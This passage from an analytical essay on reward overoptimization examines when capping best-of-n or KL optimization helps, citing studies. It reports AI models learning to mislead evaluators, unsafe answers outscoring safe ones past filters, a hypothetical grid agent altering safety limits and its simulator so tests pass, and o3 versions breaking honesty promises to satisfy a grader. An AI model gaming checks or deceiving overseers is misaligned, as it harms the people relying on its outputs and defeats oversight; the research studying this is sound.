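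Their analysis also shows that, in this case, the correlation between proxy reward and true value among the selected outputs falls towards zero as selection gets stronger, even though average true value keeps rising. They call this benign Goodhart. Falling correlation is a common warning sign, but a developer who stopped because of it here would stop too early.

A rise and fall needs a more complicated kind of dependence. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which true value is normal with standard deviation 1, and answers with a value between −1 and 1 have a normal error with standard deviation 2. All other answers have no error. Very high scores then nearly always belong to answers with a true value of at most 1, so further selection can't raise the average past 1. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but among these answers, those with a value near 1 are the likeliest to reach a very high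 score.)

Quality falls if we change the example slightly so that only answers with a true value below −1 have the random error. True value then averages about 1.2 among answers that score above 1 (18% of the total), but about −1.0 among those that score above 4 (about one in 1,800). Most of the highest-scoring answers are bad, even though the error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of true value.

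Heavy-tailed errors can also do more harm when they depend on true value. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case in which true value averages 1 and can't be negative, and worse outputs tend to have larger errors. As selection gets stronger, average true value falls towards zero. In one version, it is about 0.0025 among outputs that score above 20. Errors with a somewhat lighter tail bring true value down faster here, because a large error is then a surer sign of a bad output. Tail heaviness alone is therefore a poor guide to how much harm overoptimization will do.

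### Competition between correct and incorrect answers

For tasks with right and wrong answers, best-of-n succeeds when the highest-scoring correct answer beats the highest-scoring incorrect one. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* gives the highest of n normal scores as roughly μ + σ√(2 ln n), where μ is the mean and σ the standard deviation. As n grows, the standard deviations of the correct and incorrect scores therefore come to matter more than their means.

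Applied to public sets of sampled answers to mathematics and programming problems, this theory predicts four kinds of curve:

| Higher average score | Larger variance | Share of cases | Predicted accuracy as n grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | Incorrect answers | 71% | Rises, then falls |
| Correct answers | Correct answers | 18% | Keeps rising |
| Incorrect answers | Incorrect answers | 10% | Falls |
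| Incorrect answers | Correct answers | 1% | Falls, then recovers |

The first row seems to support premise 1 strongly, but the fall may come very late. Accuracy turns down at about

$$n^* = \exp\!\left(\frac{(\mu_c-\mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w-\sigma_c)^2}\right)$$

where c stands for correct answers and w for wrong ones. If the gap between the means is three times the gap between the standard deviations, n* is about 90. If it is five times as large, n* is about 270,000.

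For the four reward models on which the paper gives detailed figures, accuracy averaged over all the problems kept rising with more draws, and was 3 to 6 percentage points higher at 8,192 draws than at 32. A cap at 32 draws would lose that gain, but it would help a great deal on some problems. With the 1.7-billion-parameter Skywork model, accuracy on the problems where overoptimization occurred fell from 15.8% at 32 draws to 3.7% at 8,192.

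The paper proposes a cap that varies by problem and needs no correctness labels. It fits two normal distributions to the scores, treats the higher-scoring group as correct and stops drawing near the estimated n*. On the problems where overoptimization had reduced accuracy to 3.7%, the cap raised it to 7.9%, half of what 32 draws achieved. Overall accuracy stayed the same with 28% fewer draws.

Heavy-tailed scores don't necessarily make accuracy fall. Suppose half of all answers are correct, and the probability of a score above x is x⁻² for correct answers and x⁻³ for incorrect ones. Both tails are heavy, but correct answers have the heavier one. Among 1,000 answers, the best correct one typically scores around 22 and the best incorrect one around 8. Best-of-n picks an incorrect answer about 6% of the time at 1,000 draws and 2% at 10,000. If the tails were swapped, more draws would eventually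 make a correct pick very unlikely.

This doesn't contradict the theorem about heavy-tailed errors, which assumes that errors are independent of true value. If a heavy-tailed error were independent of correctness, the scores of right and wrong answers would have equally heavy tails, and best-of-n would do no better than a single draw as n grows. In the example, however, an extreme score is evidence that the answer is correct.

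### Opposite effects on the cost of a cap

When independent errors have the heavier tail, stopping early loses little compared with optimizing much further, because further optimization brings true value back to the base policy's level. But the developer can't rely on a KL budget to make the system stop, and needs a pointwise bound, or a χ² limit if the variance is finite.

If true value has the heavier tail, stopping early at any point forgoes a large gain in true value. Suppose the proxy is perfect and true value has the Pareto distribution from the first example. The table compares the gain from best-of-n in this case with the gain when true value is normally distributed with the same variance.

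| Draws | Gain, Pareto value | Gain, normal value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 4.8 | 2.2 |
| 1,000 | 12.0 | 2.8 |

A cap at ten draws keeps 47% of the best-of-1,000 gain when the true value is normally distributed, but only 12% when it is Pareto-distributed. In the Pareto case, most of the gain comes from rare, exceptional outputs, and pointwise bounds prevent a system from making those common. A KL budget would allow enormous true gains in this case, for the same reason that it allows enormous errors when the proxy's error is heavy-tailed.

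Kwa and colleagues raise a similar problem with limiting the reward itself. A fixed maximum and minimum would protect against extreme errors in the reward. But financial returns are heavy-tailed, so a stock-trading system with these limits would have no incentive to increase its largest gains or reduce its largest losses, which matter most.

A developer can't tell from heavy-tailed proxy scores alone whether true value or error produces them. The highest-scoring outputs will be exceptional if the cause is true value, but of ordinary quality if it is independent errors. Carefully rating even a small number of these outputs could therefore show whether a tight cap would prevent useless optimization or give up most of the benefit.

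## Harms that average quality scores do not show

Rating a sample of outputs helps a developer place a cap only if the ratings reflect what people care about, as premise 5 assumes they do. But raters can misjudge the outputs they see, and a serious harm may be too rare to appear in the sample or noticeably affect its average.

### The gold reward is also a proxy

The gold-model experiments measured the gap between small reward models and the large one that supplied their training labels. They could not measure the gap between those labels and what people want, and Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work. They also warn that different reward models are substantially correlated, so results from the artificial setup may not carry over to real ones. If the proxy and gold models share a flaw, a policy that exploits it raises both scores, so the gold curve does not show the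 damage.

In the invented best-of-n example with α = 1 and β = 0.2, gold reward peaks at 1,400 draws. If the real benefit to people follows the same law with β = 0.4, it peaks at about 12 draws and is back at the base policy's level by 1,400. A cap at 12 draws then gives up a quarter of the peak gain in gold reward but none of the peak gain in real benefit, while a cap at the gold peak loses the whole gain in real benefit. If the gold model instead undervalues good answers of an unfamiliar kind, real benefit may keep rising after gold reward falls, and a cap at the gold peak would give up more than the gold curve shows.

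Gao and colleagues also think that systems able to manipulate a proxy deliberately, unlike the ones they tested, might suddenly depart from the measured trends. If so, researchers could not foresee the change from the smooth curves of weaker systems.

### Approval without correctness

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training a model on an imitation of human feedback makes people more likely to accept its wrong answers. They used PPO to train 7-billion-parameter models on two tasks with known answers. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long text and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote programs.

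The reward for the reading questions came from one of two reward models, trained either on people's judgements of similar arguments or on general chat preferences. The reward for a program depended on passing the problem's two simplest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on two or three simple tests of their own. After training, 45 evaluators judged answers from the original and trained models without knowing which model had produced them. They had three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program.

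| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted, before training | Wrong answers accepted, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they were not careless. When the researchers trained on correctness instead, correctness improved and wrong answers misled evaluators far less often. A developer who treated approval as true quality would have seen a rising curve and loosened the cap for little gain in correctness.

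A later attempt to reproduce part of the experiment casts doubt on how typical these results are. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) found that the training code cut the reading passages to about a tenth of their average length. In 86% to 88% of cases, the shortened passage no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model was given no passage at all, so it could reward an argument only for sounding right.

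They reran the general reward model setting with a newer language model and gave both models the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. With the newer model and the passages cut as before, accuracy stayed close to chance. They did not rerun the other two settings or repeat the human study, but they found that the code also shortened about a third of the programming problems. Wen and colleagues told them that the limited information was part of the design, since real evaluators often can't check everything either.

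The 2024 figures are therefore poor evidence of how much ordinary RLHF misleads people, and better evidence of what happens in training when neither the policy nor the reward model has the information to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and dispute only how strongly this experiment demonstrates it.

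People can also approve of an answer and regret it later. *RLHS* (2025) reports a human study in a marketplace setting that compared training on immediate feedback with training on feedback given in hindsight. The model trained on immediate feedback satisfied its users slightly more at first, but their satisfaction dropped significantly once they learned how things had turned out, and their true utility was lower than that of the hindsight-trained model's users. This shows that ratings collected too early can favour the worse of two systems. The study did not compare different amounts of optimization, so it does not show where real benefit peaks.

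### A one-in-a-million disaster

Even raters who judge every answer correctly can miss a rare harm. If one in a million of the base policy's outputs is disastrous and the proxy ranks these outputs highest, best-of-1,000 sampling raises the rate to about one in a thousand.

Disasters this rare would hardly move the curve. In the invented example, best-of-1,000 gains 1.25 in gold reward. If the gold model scores a disaster 5 points below the usual selected answer, disasters lower the average by 0.005. If a researcher averages the scores for 1,000 prompts, and those scores have a standard deviation of 1, the standard error is about 0.03, six times the effect of the disasters. There is also a 37% chance that the sample contains no disaster.

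A five-point penalty may be far too small, because reward models learn from comparisons of ordinary answers, which don't train them to score a disaster thousands of times worse than a dull reply. The table shows the best number of draws if each disaster does far more damage than that. Net gain is the gold reward gained minus the expected damage from the additional disasters.

| Damage per disaster, in points of gold reward | Best n | Gain in gold reward at that n | Net gain at that n | Net gain at the gold peak (n = 1,400) |
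|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,400 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 100 | 300 | 1.23 | 1.20 | 1.11 |
| 1,000 | 74 | 1.16 | 1.08 | −0.15 |
| 10,000 | 16 | 0.99 | 0.84 | −12.7 |

If a disaster does 1,000 points of damage, the right cap is 74 draws, far below the gold peak. This cap loses 7% of the peak gain in gold reward and prevents an expected 1.3 points of damage. If a disaster does 10,000 points of damage, the right cap is 16 draws, which loses 21% of the peak gain. A developer who worries about such disasters should therefore calculate how much gold reward is lost at these tighter caps rather than near the peak.

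This protection sacrifices more gold reward as proxies improve on ordinary answers. Suppose β falls to 0.1, as in the earlier example of a better reward model, but the proxy still ranks disasters highest. With 1,000 points of damage per disaster, the best cap is now about 150 draws. Its gold reward is 0.27 lower than at 1,400 draws, a loss three times as large as before. The cap is still worthwhile because 1,400 draws would add about 1.4 points of expected damage.

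The calculation requires the base rate of disasters, which is hard to measure. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a million, a developer would have to check about three million outputs and find no disasters. The calculation also assumes the worst about the proxy. If the proxy ranked disasters last, drawing two outputs would make a disaster almost impossible.

### Unsafe answers that pass a filter

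Developers often screen outputs with a safety model before ranking them, which should prevent disastrous outputs from being selected. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) studies what happens when the safety model is imperfect. The system draws n answers, discards those the safety model rejects and keeps the highest-scoring answer that remains.

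They prove that small average errors do not make this safe. If a fraction ε of answers are unsafe, pass the filter and outscore every safe answer, the system selects one of them with probability

$$1-(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

When ε is one in a million, the typical error of both the filter and the reward model can be as small as 0.001, yet the chance of selecting an unsafe answer still reaches 63% at a million draws. More generally, if the scores of unsafe answers that pass the filter have a sufficiently heavier upper tail than those of safe answers, selecting an unsafe answer becomes almost certain as the number of draws n grows.

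The researchers then drew 256 answers from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to each of 714 prompts from benchmarks of harmful requests. They filtered the answers with Llama Guard, a safety model, and used a separate classifier to identify which of the selected answers were unsafe. With a single draw, 9.1% of the answers that passed the filter were unsafe. At n = 256, the share was 13.4% with the Beaver reward model but only 6.8% with a Skywork reward model.

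The filter and the answers were the same for Beaver and Skywork, so the difference came from the ranking. At n = 256, only 1.6% of cases had no safe answer. Nearly all the other unsafe selections happened because an unsafe answer scored higher than the safe ones, which occurred in 11.7% of cases with Beaver and 5.3% with Skywork.

With Beaver, the downside of a tight cap looks smaller because the cap prevents harm. It looks larger with Skywork, where stopping at one draw gives more unsafe answers than using all 256. Also with Skywork, a softer selection rule with a χ² penalty gave 8.7% unsafe answers, more than ordinary best-of-n. These shares depend on an automatic classifier and on prompts written to provoke harmful answers, so they don't measure how often ordinary users would see them.

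For unsafe selections under a χ² cap, Wachi and colleagues prove a special case of the earlier limit, σ√χ². If a share κ of the answers that pass the filter are unsafe, selection can change that share by at most

$$\sqrt{\chi^2\,\kappa(1-\kappa)}$$

A cap on χ² divergence gives little protection against very rare harms. With χ² = 1, the share of unsafe outputs could rise from one in a million to about one in a thousand. Best-of-3 sampling has a similar χ² divergence, 0.8, but can raise that share to at most three in a million, because it makes no output more than three times as likely. A χ² cap that controls average error well may therefore be too loose for disasters, and a pointwise bound like the one for best-of-3 gives much stronger protection.

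### Constraint violations in robot control

*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering*, which also tested soft best-of-n, counted harm separately from success in its robot experiments. The robot had to grip objects correctly and move them while avoiding obstacles and simulated human hands. At each decision, a simulator predicted the result of each candidate movement and scored it for safety and progress. The experiments compared an accurate simulator with three flawed ones, which mispredicted where objects would be or made the arm respond too weakly or too strongly.

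| | One candidate | 75 candidates, flawed simulators | 75 candidates, accurate simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts with a violation | 10.3% | 9.1% | 4.5% |
| Attempts completed without a violation | 43.8% | 47.0% | 49.8% |

On average, a cap at one candidate looks worse when harm is counted. The cap gives up some safe completions and does not reduce violations, even compared with the flawed simulators.

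In some individual tasks, however, violations rose with the number of candidates. When the robot had to place a banana and the simulator underestimated the arm's response, violations rose from 40% of attempts with 5 candidates to 80% with 50. The robot completed the task every time, so a completion score would not have shown the harm. In a group of tasks near human hands, violations rose from 10% with 30 candidates to 18% with 75. Capping the number of candidates at the right level would have reduced violations in both cases. But the researchers picked these examples because the effect was large, and each banana figure comes from ten attempts.

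When the simulator's predicted positions contained errors, rejecting every movement it predicted to be unsafe still let some unsafe movements through. The number of decisions that led to an undetected unsafe movement rose from 95 with 5 candidates to 161 with 75, because more candidates meant more chances that an unsafe movement would score well and be predicted safe.

### Harms the base policy already commits

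A cap limits how much harm optimization can add, but it does not remove the harm the base policy already does. Even the tightest possible cap would leave the robot violating constraints in 10.3% of attempts and 9.1% of the filtered chat answers unsafe. For common harms, a cap does not even limit what optimization adds. If the base policy does something harmful 10% of the time, a pointwise bound of ten allows the optimized policy to do it every time.

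However, a developer could keep a tight cap and still remove common harms, given a good enough way to detect them, because a pointwise bound does not stop outputs from becoming less likely. For example, if a proxy reliably scored the worst 10% of outputs lowest, a quantilizer with q = 0.9 would remove them all. This takes only 0.11 nats of KL divergence, and no remaining output becomes more than 1.11 times as likely.

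Best-of-n removes less harm when n is small, and none when n is one. If a harm appears in 10% of responses, two independent draws both contain it 1% of the time, so selecting between them with a reliable detector would cut the harm rate from 10% to 1%. A cap of one draw prevents this reduction, while a cap of two allows it.

### Catastrophe and limited capability

Marklund and colleagues assume that the starting policy, chosen without any knowledge of its environment, does little harm. It may be useless, but it is too incompetent to cause a catastrophe. In their model, the danger comes from a highly capable system that maximizes a fixed score for outcomes.

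One example is a coding agent that manages an electricity grid and earns reward for few outages and for passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The agent relaxes the limits and alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. Both measures of quality look good until a catastrophic blackout occurs.

The main theorem gives a minimum amount of information that a designer must supply to avoid such results. Let v be the average true reward below which performance counts as catastrophic, and v₀ a smaller number based on what a perfect optimizer achieves when its goal has nothing to do with people's wishes. Let p be the highest chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome. Then the score must contain at least this many bits of information about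 true reward:

$$\frac{1}{p}\left(v\log_2\frac{v}{v_0}+(1-v)\log_2\frac{1-v}{1-v_0}\right)$$

The part in brackets grows as safe outcomes become rarer. The bound includes the factor 1/p because any one safe outcome will probably be unattainable, so the designer has to convey many alternatives. With v = 0.5, v₀ = 0.001 and p equal to one in a million, the minimum is about 4 million bits. One comparison between two outcomes supplies at most one bit, so the designer would need at least that many comparisons. Marklund and colleagues expect real cases to need far more information, since describing a single outcome might take terabytes.

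The proof assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one blackout is bad reveals nothing about another. An extended version lets similar outcomes share a reward, but still assumes that one group's reward reveals nothing about another's. People's wishes have far more structure, and a system that learned this structure might need much less information. The theorem also covers only systems that maximize a fixed score when in use. Marklund and colleagues leave open whether it extends to systems that developers train and then freeze.

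Where the theorem's assumptions hold, a cap looks far better than unlimited optimization, which ends in catastrophe. But the theorem doesn't show that a cap forgoes little compared with other approaches. Goldilocks' law guarantees only that some limited amount of optimization improves on the starting point, and the improvement could be tiny. Marklund and colleagues suggest that a system might instead keep learning what people want as it acts. If that worked, a capped system could achieve much less than one that kept learning.

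### Models that side with the grader

Harm can also go unnoticed when a system behaves well for the wrong reason. A model that does what its developers want and one that does whatever its grader rewards will give the same answers, and so get the same gold reward, as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what a model believed. They trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents, such as articles and memos. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who prefer honesty, and the other reversed these preferences. The researchers then gave each copy a task in which it could keep a promise to be honest or break it to finish the work.

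They applied the test to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a reinforcement learning run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% |
| Later | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Later versions also sided more with the grader on average across 14 coding evaluations with disagreements about harmless matters such as quotation mark style. Their preferences between other authorities, such as users and company leaders, changed comparatively little.

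In a separate experiment with versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, training the model to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 points. Optimizing against a flawed check can therefore accompany a broader tendency to follow the grader's preferences.

These results make the case for a cap look stronger, since stopping earlier would have produced a model that sided with its grader less often. But the experiment compared stages of training, not KL budgets, and Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested. The trend was also stronger in some coding evaluations than in others.

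Stopping early would not have produced an honest model. Before exposure to the invented documents, the earlier version broke its promise more often than either of its retrained copies. The extra training also made the later version more capable, and the experiment did not measure how much of that gain would have been lost by stopping earlier.
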